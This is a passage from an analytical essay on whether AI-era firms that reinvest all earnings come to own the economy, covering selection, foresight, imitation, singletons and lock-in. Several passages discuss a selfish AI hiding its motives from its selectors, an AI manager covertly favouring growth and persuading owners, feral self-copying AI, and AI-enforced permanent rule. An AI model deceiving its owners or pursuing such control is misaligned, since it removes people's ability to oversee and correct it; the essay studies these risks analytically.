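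Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shows AI undergoes selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but then draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection. Lewontin's three conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals, but dog breeders, working under the same conditions, have produced meek and obedient ones.

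Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich count AI systems as domesticated by that standard, because people decide which models to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could select AI systems for lethality just as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money, they would become feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

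Boudry and Friederich also place AI on Godfrey-Smith's scale, which ranks populations by how closely they resemble textbook cases of natural selection. AI is some distance from those cases because companies borrow from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and because designers can foresee some of the effects of a change and replace a whole system at once. Firms like A and B resemble another of their marginal cases, empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

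Boudry and Friederich argue that breeders can keep control when companies compete, because customers and regulators do much of the selecting in a market. Their example is aviation, which became safer while airlines competed. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

This part of the reply applies poorly to reinvestment, because passengers notice crashes but have no reason to look at dividends. Owners are best placed to select for a reinvestment rate, and they have an advantage over anyone selecting for good motives because they can see whether a payout has arrived. Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that a selfish AI would hide its motives from its selectors. They reply that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain, and that a Darwinian process would have to build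 up the deceit over many generations without the designers reacting. An AI manager that secretly preferred growth to payouts couldn't hide the missing money for long, though it might persuade the owners that its projects were a better use of it.

But control by owners doesn't prevent selection among owners. Suppose one dog breeder keeps every puppy for breeding and another sells half of each litter. The dogs may be equally docile, yet the first breeder ends up with nearly all of them. In the same way, an owner who tells obedient AI managers to reinvest everything gains on an owner who wants an income, and nobody has to intend the result. Obedience helps this process, because an obedient manager keeps the owner's policy in place for longer. Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore weakens Hendrycks's prediction about the character of AI systems more than it weakens a prediction about wealth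 shares.

### When one round is enough

None of this rules out the runaway machine with no stopping circuit, which needs only one step of selection. The commenter who raised that example under Yudkowsky's post also cited Hanson's scenario of colonists who spread through space and burn up its resources as they go. The colonists need not become more complex, but a type that was very rare at the start would eventually dominate the frontier.

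A policy of reinvesting everything looks like the missing circuit, because a firm can follow it by never deciding to pay a dividend. In the two-firm example nobody founds a new firm, so by Yudkowsky's measure no generations pass, but firm A still comes to own nearly everything.

His measure of bits leads to the same conclusion. He counts only bankruptcy, but growth sorts firms every year, even when none fails. If each doubling of A's size relative to B counts as one bit, the example gives about 2.5 bits in twenty years and 5 bits in forty. That is few, but specifying a reinvestment rate takes little more. Picking one of the eleven rates from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points takes about 3.5 bits, and picking a rate to the nearest percentage point takes about 6.7.

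A firm, however, differs from a runaway replicator, whose copies each work as well as the last until the material runs out. Reinvested earnings make a firm grow only if it spends them well, and that depends on more than a single number such as its reinvestment rate.

### Where a strategy becomes complex

Most of the difficulty is in choosing what to invest in, because good choices depend on circumstances. A rule based on just ten yes-or-no facts about a project has to cover 1,024 combinations, so specifying it fully could take up to 1,024 bits. Sensible rules are shorter because the facts usually fit a pattern, but they can still require far more than the 5 bits that forty years of sorting supply.

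A firm also has to limit how much it invests. Suppose a project gains 60% or loses 50% each year with equal chances. Its average return is 5%, but a firm that stakes all its assets on it every year will typically shrink by about 11% a year, because one gain and one loss multiply its assets by 0.8. A firm that stakes a sixth of its assets each year and keeps the rest in cash typically grows by about 0.4% a year. Removing the stop circuit alone would therefore ruin this firm, although the self-replicating machine would thrive without it.

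Finally, the firm has to guard what it accumulates against theft, fraud, lawsuits and its own managers. At a 20% annual return, a firm that reinvests everything but loses 5% of its assets a year grows no faster than a firm that reinvests 75% and loses nothing. It is hard to guard assets with a fixed rule because thieves and rivals change their methods. In nature, contests like this require both sides to keep adapting.

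Firms can design these abilities without waiting for selection to build them. People designed the auditors, insurers and investment committees that firms already have, and an AI manager might design better ones. On Yudkowsky's account of where complexity comes from, the market then chooses among finished designs, each with its own reinvestment rate alongside its other features.

This makes it harder to predict which reinvestment rate will survive. Suppose that firms earn returns between 5% and 25% and reinvest between 50% and 60% of them. At a 55% reinvestment rate, raising the return from 5% to 25% adds 11 percentage points to a firm's yearly growth, while at a 15% return, raising the reinvestment rate from 50% to 60% adds only 1.5. The market would mostly sort firms by their skill at investing, and the surviving reinvestment rate could be whatever the most skilful firm happened to use.

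## The case that foresight and imitation leave selection little to act on

Selection on reinvestment needs firms to keep reinvesting at different rates. But managers can foresee that a low rate will leave them behind and raise it in time, and those who don't can copy a rival that is pulling ahead. If most managers do one or the other, the economy could end up reinvesting nearly everything without much wealth changing hands.

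### Accumulate first, spend later

The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out the argument from foresight in 2013. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. Their goals conflict, but both should start by accumulating resources, because each can then do more for its own goal. Christiano thought evolution hadn't produced this pattern so far because animals don't work backwards from distant goals and people can't hand on their values intact. A founder who wants her organisation to outlive her has to hire staff, and its aims drift towards whatever the staff want.

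If AI systems could plan far ahead and build successors with the same aims, selection would no longer favour one set of aims over another. It would still favour patience, because agents who cared only about the near term would spend their resources and lose influence. Christiano's argument therefore leaves selection a narrower role. It can move wealth from impatient agents to patient ones, but the patient ones all reinvest heavily and differ little from one another.

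The two-firm example shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose both owners want to build hospitals. B's owner pays for them out of her dividends, which total 4,426 over forty years, and she still has a firm worth 4,526 at the end. A's owner builds nothing until year 40, when she has 146,977 to spend, about 16 times the combined value of B's dividends and firm. B's owner has good reason to switch to A's policy unless she thinks a hospital today is worth far more than one in forty years. Until year 40, A grows at the same rate as a firm whose owner never plans to spend anything.

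Having a goal other than growth does little by itself to slow an agent's growth. A common illustration is a race between two civilisations to settle other galaxies, in which one wants only to spread and the other wants to create happy lives eventually. The second civilisation can send the same self-copying probes with one extra instruction to change course when there is nothing left to reach. If the instruction slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. The argument depends on the race ending, which it does because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. If there were always more to claim, even a tiny handicap would eventually decide the outcome.

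Owners who have to eat carry a larger handicap, and its size depends on whether their spending grows with their wealth. Suppose an owner starts with assets W₀, earns r on them continuously and spends a fixed amount c each year. Her assets after t years are

W(t) = (W₀ − c/r)e^(rt) + c/r

Her wealth, as a share of that of a rival who started level and spends nothing, falls and levels off at 1 − c/(rW₀). With assets of 100, a return of 20% and fixed spending of 1 a year, she ends up 95% as rich as the rival. If she instead spends 1% of her assets every year, she is 67% as rich after forty years, and the gap is still widening. Foresight can therefore match pure accumulation only if owners' spending does not grow in proportion to their wealth.

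### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) later turned this idea into an explicit assumption for arguments about AI safety. He supposes that whatever strategy an AI with the wrong aims might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would capture about as much "flexible influence". Applied to reinvestment, the assumption implies that a heavy reinvestor has no built-in advantage, because anyone with similar resources can reinvest just as heavily.

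In the comments on the post, Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these debates, argued that this was more a goal than an assumption, since people would have to work to make it true. Much of their exchange concerned people's lack of interest in the distant future. Christiano proposed counting only people's long-term preferences. An AI that cares more about the future would then gain a one-time advantage, after which the contest would continue as before. Wei Dai called this too glib, because a single loss could still take away much of the future's potential value from people, and he wasn't sure the advantage would come only once.

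The disagreement matters because, in the equation above, a fixed annual cost reduces share once, while a cost proportional to wealth keeps reducing it. Most people's spending rises with their income, which puts them closer to the second case. Christiano accepted that people might neglect the long term. He added that they might also make the mistake of handing their resources to an AI whose aims they haven't secured, because it seems like a good idea at the time.

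Wei Dai also pointed out that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI that defers to its user will go along with the user's mistakes. Christiano replied that he had in mind a broad instruction, such as to make money for the user and keep the user in control of the company and its profits. An AI manager with that instruction could choose a high reinvestment rate without the owner understanding why. But if the owner asked for a dividend, the manager would have to pay it, so its foresight helps only as far as the owner allows.

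### Agents that can't or won't match

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that strategy-stealing works in general. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), he separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is a negative-sum contest, such as an arms race, in which everyone would prefer to compete less and can escape if they coordinate. The second, harder problem is a contest in which some agents' values give them an advantage that others can't copy.

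His main example is a "locust-like" agent, which values growth and consuming resources for their own sake. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something wouldn't do that, and it couldn't bargain with the locust, because the locust values the race itself. The economic counterpart is a firm that values size itself and would accept almost any waste to grow faster. A firm that wants to spend its wealth eventually can match a high reinvestment rate, but it can't match waste that would leave it with nothing to spend.

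Carlsmith gives other ways the assumption might fail:

- Some agents refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- Winning might require exploitation or suffering, which some agents object to in itself.
- Good values may include protecting frail humans, which creates a vulnerability.
- Agents that don't mind their values changing save the cost of preventing it.
- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
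- Less cautious or reflective agents might move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

Most of these affect an agent's returns or its safety. If two firms both reinvested everything, the one that refused to cheat could still grow more slowly. Foresight can therefore equalize reinvestment rates without equalizing growth, and the market would then keep selecting between firms for reasons that have little to do with how much they reinvest.

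Carlsmith also describes a pressure on planners' own values. Agents that begin to value power or resources for their own sake may gain an edge, and selection would then favour that change. An owner who accumulates for forty years to build hospitals may no longer want to build them by the end. Her reinvestment rate would be the same until year 40 whether or not her purpose had changed, so no one would find out before then.

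His distinction also means that foresight might lower reinvestment. Suppose two owners care about their relative size and each reinvests everything only because the other does. If both cut their rates to 80%, their relative size would stay the same and both could spend more. Foresighted owners would see this and might agree on a lower rate if they could make the agreement binding. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better coordination will prevent many wasteful contests, though it wouldn't restrain a locust.

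### Does caring about the future bring influence?

*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) is the most direct published criticism of Christiano's 2013 argument. Crawford reconstructs the argument as three premises, the first of which is that those who care most about the future will have disproportionate influence over it. Crawford calls these people longtermists and everyone else shorttermists.

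Crawford presents the strongest version of the argument before criticising it. His model uses the replicator equation, the same share equation applied to the two firms earlier, with each group's "propagation rate" in place of asset growth. If longtermists who share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, against 1 for the shorttermists, they make up about 60% after ten periods. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who also care about the distant future but have very different values. They start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8. Both groups outgrow the shorttermists because they are patient, but the longtermists who share Christiano's values peak at just over 20% and then decline as the faster-spreading fanatics keep growing.

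Crawford disputes the first premise itself, arguing that people who care about the future have more reason to hesitate. They think more about how much could go wrong, they know how uncertain the consequences of drastic action are, and they doubt whether they would endorse their current values on reflection. Shorttermists can act boldly and change the future without meaning to. Crawford's example is Donald Trump, whom he considers probably a shorttermist, and whose decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

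This objection applies mainly to drastic and irreversible acts, such as permanently fixing a society's values. Keeping earnings in a firm is usually easier to reverse, because the owner can still pay them out later. An owner who is unsure what the money should be for therefore has a reason to keep it in the firm. Caution matters more in choosing investments, because an owner who reinvests everything in safe projects may grow no faster than a bolder one who earns a higher return and pays out part of it.

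A more basic doubt is whether anyone plans far enough ahead. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, the philosopher Aron Vallinder discusses Hanson's prediction that long views will come to dominate, and the history behind it. Predators and prey plan for part of a chase, chimpanzees and ravens plan their tool use hours ahead, farmers plan for a year, and modern institutions manage some plans over a few years. Vallinder admits that these are few examples from which to project a trend. He also cites evidence that more patient populations tend to have higher incomes and more physical capital. This fits the view that patience makes people richer, but wealth may instead have made them patient. Someone who plans five years ahead has little reason to copy A, which is only about 1.5 times as large as B after five years and has paid its owner nothing.

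### What happens when firms copy

Firms that don't look far ahead can still copy others. The wealth-ratio rule can include this if it tracks policies separately from owners. Let P be the share of all assets in firms that reinvest at the higher rate s₁, while the remaining firms reinvest at s₂. Then

d/dt ln(P/(1 − P)) = (s₁ − s₂)r + C

The growth term is the same as before. The copying term C is positive when more assets switch to the higher rate than away from it. Copying changes P but not who owns which assets.

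The effect depends on whom firms copy. Suppose firms meet at random, and k measures how readily a firm adopts the other's policy when it has reason to. The growth term is 0.10 a year with A's and B's policies.

| Whom firms copy | Copying term C | Effect on full reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest-growing | k | Spreads faster than growth alone would spread it |
| The most common | k(2P − 1) | Spreads if already common enough, otherwise dies out |
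| Whoever consumes most | −k | Dies out if k is above 0.10 |

If full reinvestors start with 1% of all assets, growth alone takes roughly fifty years to bring half of all assets under their policy. If owners also copy the fastest-growing, with k at 1 a year, it takes about 4.2 years. By then the original full reinvestors' share has risen from 1% to at most about 1.5%, while the economy's average reinvestment rate has risen from 50.5% to 75%. The owners of nearly half of all assets have changed their policy and kept their wealth.

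In the two-firm case, if B adopts A's policy after T years, A's size relative to B stays at e^((s₁ − s₂)rT) from then on. With a delay of four months, A ends up 3% larger than B and holds 50.8% of the assets. With a delay of ten years, A ends up 2.7 times as large and holds 73%. Selection therefore has a large effect on ownership only if rivals take many years to copy.

Vallinder describes conformist copying, in which people are disproportionately likely to copy the most common choice. Experiments have documented it well. If three out of five review sites recommend the same headphones, a conformist is more than 60% likely to buy them. This is often sensible, because the most common practice in a place is often the one that works there, but it can also stop a better practice from spreading. In the equation, full reinvestment dies out if its share of assets starts below 1/2 − 0.05/k, which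 is 40% when k is 0.5. Full reinvestors who held 30% of all assets would grow faster than everyone else, but their policy would still disappear because they would switch to the more common one.

Vallinder also describes prestige bias, a tendency to learn from people whom others admire, which can lead people to buy whatever a celebrity endorses. If owners admire visible spending, they will never copy A, which pays out nothing. Full reinvestment then loses ground whenever copying is strong enough to outweigh A's faster growth. But the biggest spender changes over time. A firm that reinvests 80% of its earnings pays out 4 in its first year, against B's 10, but it grows at 16% a year and pays out more than B after about 17 years. If owners kept copying the biggest spender, they would eventually copy a thrifty firm, provided one had lasted that long without changing its policy.

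### Copying the most profitable firm

Firms usually watch profits more closely than growth or consumption. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms seemed to have in common, because copying spares a manager from working out the best course under uncertainty. One might expect this copying to raise every firm's profits.

*The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996), a working paper that *Econometrica* published the following year, studies imitation in a standard model of competition, where a fixed number of firms choose how much to produce. The firms tend to copy successful behaviour and occasionally experiment. In the long run, they all produce the competitive quantity, at which the price equals the cost of making one more unit.

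An example in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) shows why. Three firms produce at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If each makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each earns 1,200, the most they can earn together. If each makes 30, the price is 30, each earns 900, and none can gain by changing only its own output. If one firm then tries 31, the price falls to 29 and it earns 899. Its rivals earn only 870, so they copy it because it is now the most profitable. With all three at 31, each earns 837. The same process repeats at 32 and above until each firm makes 40 units, the price is zero and nobody earns anything.

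Schaffer's spiteful firms gain ground in the same way. Firms that copy their most profitable rival will probably build more and more capacity and pay for it out of their earnings. That could give an economy a high reinvestment rate and low returns, which would also slow selection. If r fell from 20% to 2%, A would need ten times as long to gain the same ground on B.

Apesteguia and colleagues found that the result depends on the firms having identical costs. Suppose one firm has a fixed advantage worth 50 in every period. If it cuts output from 30 to 29, it earns 949 while the others earn 930. The others copy the cut because they don't know that the advantage explains the difference. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that with any such advantage, if output can change in small enough steps, the firms keep returning in the long run to every output level they could all share. In simulations,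 profits were 35% to 38% higher when one firm had the advantage.

The human subjects didn't follow the revised theory. Apesteguia and colleagues put 45 students into groups of three for 60 rounds and showed them each other's choices and earnings. The most common choice was the competitive quantity, with or without a cost difference, and profits were about 40% below the level at which no firm could gain by changing its output alone. The experiment supports the view that firms compete harder when they can see each other's results, but students choosing among 40 numbered actions, without knowing how their earnings were calculated, are in a very different position from boards setting dividends. The theoretical result may matter more for AI firms, because cheap computing power or better data could make a firm the most profitable whatever its dividend policy, and its rivals would then copy that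 policy along with everything else.

### Copying a capability and copying a payout policy

AI developers copy capabilities quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. One way developers copy is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In 2026 developers have been in dispute over its use without permission.

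If firms copied reinvestment policies as quickly as that, ownership would hardly change, as the four-month case showed. But rivals can copy a model's skills by training on its outputs, whereas a company's payout policy depends on its board and shareholders. Distillation might pass on some of a model's own habits about spending and risk, but it wouldn't oblige the company that trained the copy to cut its dividend. Payout policies are in one way easier to copy than capabilities, since listed companies publish their dividends. But owners who want an income may see a rival's policy and still not want to follow it.

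Fast copying of capabilities could even strengthen selection on reinvestment rates. When returns vary widely, the market selects mostly for investing skill, but if every firm soon has equally capable AI, returns move closer together. Suppose they all settle at 15%. A firm that reinvests 60% of its profits then grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster than one that reinvests 50%, with no differences in returns to obscure the effect. The faster-growing firm would still need about 46 years to double its size relative to the other, which gives the other's owners plenty of time to raise their reinvestment rate.

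### Four companies that raised their spending together

The largest current example of companies moving together is capital spending on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Financial Times figures compiled after first-quarter earnings and reported by Tom's Hardware. Imitation would produce a joint rise like this, but so would four companies responding separately to the same demand.

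Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, so a surge in demand for AI would reach all three at about the same time. Meta has mostly built data centres for its own products, so demand from cloud customers explains its increase in investment less well. This suggests imitation or a fear of falling behind, but Meta may also have expected AI to improve its advertising and apps. The order of announcements doesn't help much to tell these explanations apart, because the companies report their results at about the same time each quarter and each knows the others' earlier plans.

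A better test would compare each company's changes in spending with its own customer orders and with its rivals' plans from the quarter before. If rivals' plans predicted a company's spending even after accounting for its orders, shared demand would not be the whole explanation. It would still be hard to separate copying from foresight, because four companies that read the same forecasts about AI would also change their spending together.

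Higher spending raises a company's reinvestment rate only if investment grows faster than earnings, and companies can pay for some of that investment by borrowing. Companies this large rarely increase their earnings by 77% in a year, so their rates have probably risen. If all four raised their rates by similar amounts, none would gain much on the other three, but all four could gain on the rest of the economy. Imitation among the leaders can therefore remove the variation within their group while widening the group's lead over everyone else.

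This view is compatible with much of the central forecast. AI firms might well come to reinvest nearly all their earnings because their owners planned it or copied one another, even if selection never had time to act. But the view gives little reason to expect that the firms that started with the highest rates would end up owning everything. It also implies that a high rate would be easier to bring down. Owners who reinvest heavily only because they expect their rivals to do so would have reason to accept a limit that applied to all of them, whereas owners who value growth for its own sake would resist it.

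## The case that a fast takeoff ends the contest first

Selection, foresight and imitation all take time, and a fast takeoff might not leave enough. Within a few years, one company, government or alliance could get so far ahead that it decides what everyone else may do. Or the people then in power could fix the rules of ownership for good. In either case, heavy reinvestors would have only the lead they had built by then, and their reinvestment rates would matter afterwards only as far as the new rules allowed.

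### One decision-maker at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge.

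Bostrom thinks a singleton could form when one agency gets a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and uses it to stop others from catching up. Surveillance and other security technologies might then let it suppress internal challengers forever. Among the advantages he lists, a singleton could reshape the "fitness function", the rule that determines which types of agent spread. If heavy reinvestors were taking over the economy, a singleton could tax retained earnings until the reinvestors no longer grew faster than anyone else.

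A singleton could also choose to let the contest continue. Bostrom points out that a singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. If the singleton kept the peace and otherwise left markets alone, firms would keep reinvesting at different rates and their wealth shares would keep diverging.

Bostrom considers it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main evidence is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, accepts the trend but replies that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time in which Earth can support life. This reply matters a great deal for the very long run but much less here,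 because a million years would outlast any contest between reinvestors considered in this section.

### Three ways to stop competition

Assadi describes what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than the people they displaced. An economy that put nearly all its output into further growth would be a modern equivalent if hardly anyone wanted to live in it.

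He argues that three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no coordination, given that) × P(no defensive advantage, given both)

Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers. Figures of 50%, 70% and 60% give a minimum of 21%. Someone who expected a fast takeoff to produce a world government, and so put the first figure at 10%, would get about 4%. Assadi concludes that a person needs very confident beliefs about the future to dismiss the possibility.

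A takeoff could make coordination both easier and harder. Better technology might help rivals make binding deals. Assadi mentions treaties that require each side to put large sums in escrow, and robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. But he doubts that advanced AI systems could easily prove their intentions by sharing their code, because a large neural network may be as opaque to the system itself as a brain is to its owner. Negotiations also take time. Even if owners agreed to limit reinvestment jointly, someone would have to check that they complied. Accountants already treat most research spending as a running cost, so a firm could fairly easily get around a limit on reported investment.

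A defensive advantage makes the contest less important without stopping it. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders, who kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. In the two-firm example, B's owner has assets of 673 after twenty years and an income of about 67 a year to spend. If nobody can take these from her, her shrinking share of the world's wealth does her no harm until A uses its greater wealth to outbid or coerce her.

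### Fixing the rules

Rulers have always wanted to make their arrangements permanent, and have always failed, partly because they die and their successors disagree with them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could remove this obstacle. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, restates their argument in steps:

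1. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for example by building every military and police system to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
4. As newer systems learn and change, it reloads the original and uses it to check that they still follow the constitution.

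MacAskill adds that those in power needn't make their rule permanent all at once. A government that could secure itself for ten years might use that time to develop ways to secure itself for twenty more, and then forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment would then come well before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

Lock-in could help selection, depending on what the constitution contains. A constitution that fixed each group's share of output would end the contest, but one that protected private property absolutely and banned taxes on wealth would prolong it by removing the main threats to large fortunes. MacAskill also expects some future owners to live indefinitely, as digital minds or through medicine, and to be able to fix their own preferences. An owner who lived indefinitely with a fixed preference for growth would keep reinvesting at the same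 rate for as long as there was anything to invest in.

MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it is likely enough to matter. The argument had less support when Holden Karnofsky used it to argue that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". The later work makes a better case that lock-in is technically possible than that whoever comes out ahead would choose it and agree on what to lock in.

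### How many doublings the contest takes

The case for an early end rests partly on how slow selection is, and arithmetic can test that. Take an owner who reinvests everything and starts with 1% of all wealth, while everyone else reinvests a fraction s of the same return r. The ratio of her wealth to theirs starts at 1/99 and must rise to 1 before she owns half. By the rule for two firms, the logarithm of the ratio rises by (1 − s)r a year, so the time she needs is

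t = ln 99 / ((1 − s)r)

Her own assets grow in that time by a factor of e^(rt) = 99^(1/(1 − s)), which does not depend on the return.

| | Rivals reinvest 90% | Rivals reinvest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years at a 5% return | 919 | 184 |
| Years at a 30% return | 153 | 31 |
| Years at a 100% return | 46 | 9 |
| Doublings of her own assets | 66 | 13 |
| Doublings of the whole economy | 61 | 8 |

When the economy grows faster, selection takes less time but the same number of economic doublings. This holds even if the return changes from year to year, as it would in a takeoff, provided that everyone earns the same return at any moment.

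The 30% row is roughly where economists who study AI begin to speak of explosive growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses the term for growth in world output of more than 30% a year. If the continuous return is 30% and nearly everyone reinvests 90% of it, the economy grows by about 31% a year. Even then, the full reinvestor needs a century and a half.

So if a singleton formed ten years into a takeoff, the contest would usually have barely begun. Against rivals who reinvest 90%, an owner who reinvests everything would see her share rise over those ten years from 1% to 1.3% at a 30% return, and to 2.7% at a 100% return. Against rivals who reinvest 50%, her share would reach 4.3% at a 30% return and 60% at a 100% return. She would own most of the economy within a decade only if the gap in reinvestment rates were wide and returns were extreme.

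### Where growth runs out

Even with no singleton, the economy might not have room for 61 doublings. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, or 13 doublings above present use, and the Sun's whole output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 44 doublings above present use. If wealth grows in step with energy use, these figures roughly limit how many doublings the contest can last.

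| Energy use reaches | Doublings from today | Her share if rivals reinvest 90% | Her share if rivals reinvest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 13 | 2.7% | 90% |
| All the Sun's output | 44 | 23% | Over 99.9% |

These shares are the same at any rate of return. They suggest that only wide gaps in reinvestment rates would have time to determine who owns the economy. She would own more than half the economy before it used all of Earth's sunlight only if her rivals reinvested less than about 65%, and before it used all of the Sun's output only if they reinvested less than about 87%.

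To finish the contest against rivals that reinvest 90% of their returns, the economy would need the energy output of nearly 100,000 stars like the Sun, which means spreading more than 200 light years in every direction. At a 100% return the contest should take only 46 years, too short for any spacecraft to reach most of those stars, so growth would slow to whatever rate the speed of light allowed.

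The assumption that wealth follows energy use could fail in either direction. Economies have been getting more output from each unit of energy, and if that continued until each unit produced about 100,000 times as much as today, even the slower contest could finish on the Sun's energy output alone. But waste heat would make Earth uninhabitable long before people used energy as fast as sunlight arrives, so the practical limit on Earth is below 13 doublings. Against rivals that reinvest 50%, the full reinvestor reaches half when energy use is only about 2% of incoming sunlight.

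Ownership would keep shifting after growth ended, because the most patient household in Becker's model gains on the others even without growth. The shift would be slow, though, because returns in that model end up so low.

### What a takeoff does change

The doublings calculation assumes that everyone earns the same return. That assumption is the most likely to fail in a takeoff, because a firm or country with better AI would earn more on its assets than one without. A rival who reinvests 90% keeps pace with a full reinvestor if its return is only 11% higher, for example 33.3% against 30%. Luck can matter even more. If one breakthrough doubles the assets of a rival who reinvests 90% at the same return, the full reinvestor must double her own assets ten times to catch up.

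Returns may also rise with size, since a larger AI company can run more experiments and train better systems. If a firm's rate of return rises by a quarter each time its assets double, a single rival 99 times larger than an investor who reinvests everything she earns has about 4.4 times her rate of return. The rival outgrows her unless it reinvests less than 23% of its earnings, and its advantage increases as the gap widens. Against a rival that reinvests 90%, she pulls ahead only if she starts with at least 72% of its assets. Under these conditions, initial size matters more than the reinvestment rate. She would not have this handicap if the rest of the economy consisted of thousands of small firms.

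The same assumption makes a head start valuable. For example, two firms might follow the same path and reinvest everything, with one a year ahead. The first doubling takes two years, and each later one takes four-fifths as long as the one before.

| Year | Leader's size (start = 1) | Leader's size relative to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 148 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 1,277 | 8.6 |
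| 9.5 | 11,000 | 30 |

If the doubling time stayed at two years, a firm with a year's lead would always be 1.4 times as large as its follower. In this model, it is 30 times as large after nine and a half years, even though both reinvest at the same rate. The formula makes the leader infinitely large in year 10, so something must run out before then. The follower then reaches the same point a year after the leader and the gap closes, unless the leader has used that year to take something the follower can't get back.

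Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, applies this reasoning to countries. Growth that keeps getting faster could let the leader in AI produce more than 99% of world output. That would give it what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Davidson stresses that the leader could get there without acting aggressively towards anyone, though he sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. According to Forethought's summary, the leader would succeed "only if it was trying hard to do so". A country that spent its gains on its citizens or let its technology spread freely might never pull away, so choices about reinvestment would still matter among the few countries in contention.

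The Industrial Revolution is the usual precedent for a fast takeoff. Assadi says that it took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But Britain's output grew roughly 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative gain from a 15% share would give only about 76%. Britain's lead also shrank as other countries industrialised. Assadi notes that several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time, in which case none would gain much on the others.

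Whether a lead lasts depends largely on how fast knowledge leaks. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets or be able to steal them. On that view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, barring an attack or a severe trade embargo. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. In the table above, a four-month lead gives a factor of 2.4 in year 9, compared with 8.6 for a one-year lead.

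The leader could also make its advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could seize the resources of the solar system, which offer about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about 30 doublings. Against rivals that reinvest 90%, a firm that reinvests everything would have raised its share only from 1% to 2.7% by the time the economy used all of Earth's sunlight. Whoever then reached space first could multiply its assets a billionfold without a higher reinvestment rate. MacAskill similarly argues that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever holds them first can keep them indefinitely, and that if governments auction them, they go to whoever is richest at the time. Earlier accumulation would matter far more in an auction than under a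 rule of first come, first served.

Rapid change also weakens selection by altering which practices work. Assadi argues that modern technology has moved too quickly for the best institutions at one stage to displace the rest before the next begins. A high reinvestment rate is more robust to this than most practices, because growth is an advantage at every level of technology. But a firm that has put all its earnings into one generation of machines loses more when the next makes them worthless than a firm that has paid out half its earnings.

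### Has a takeoff begun?

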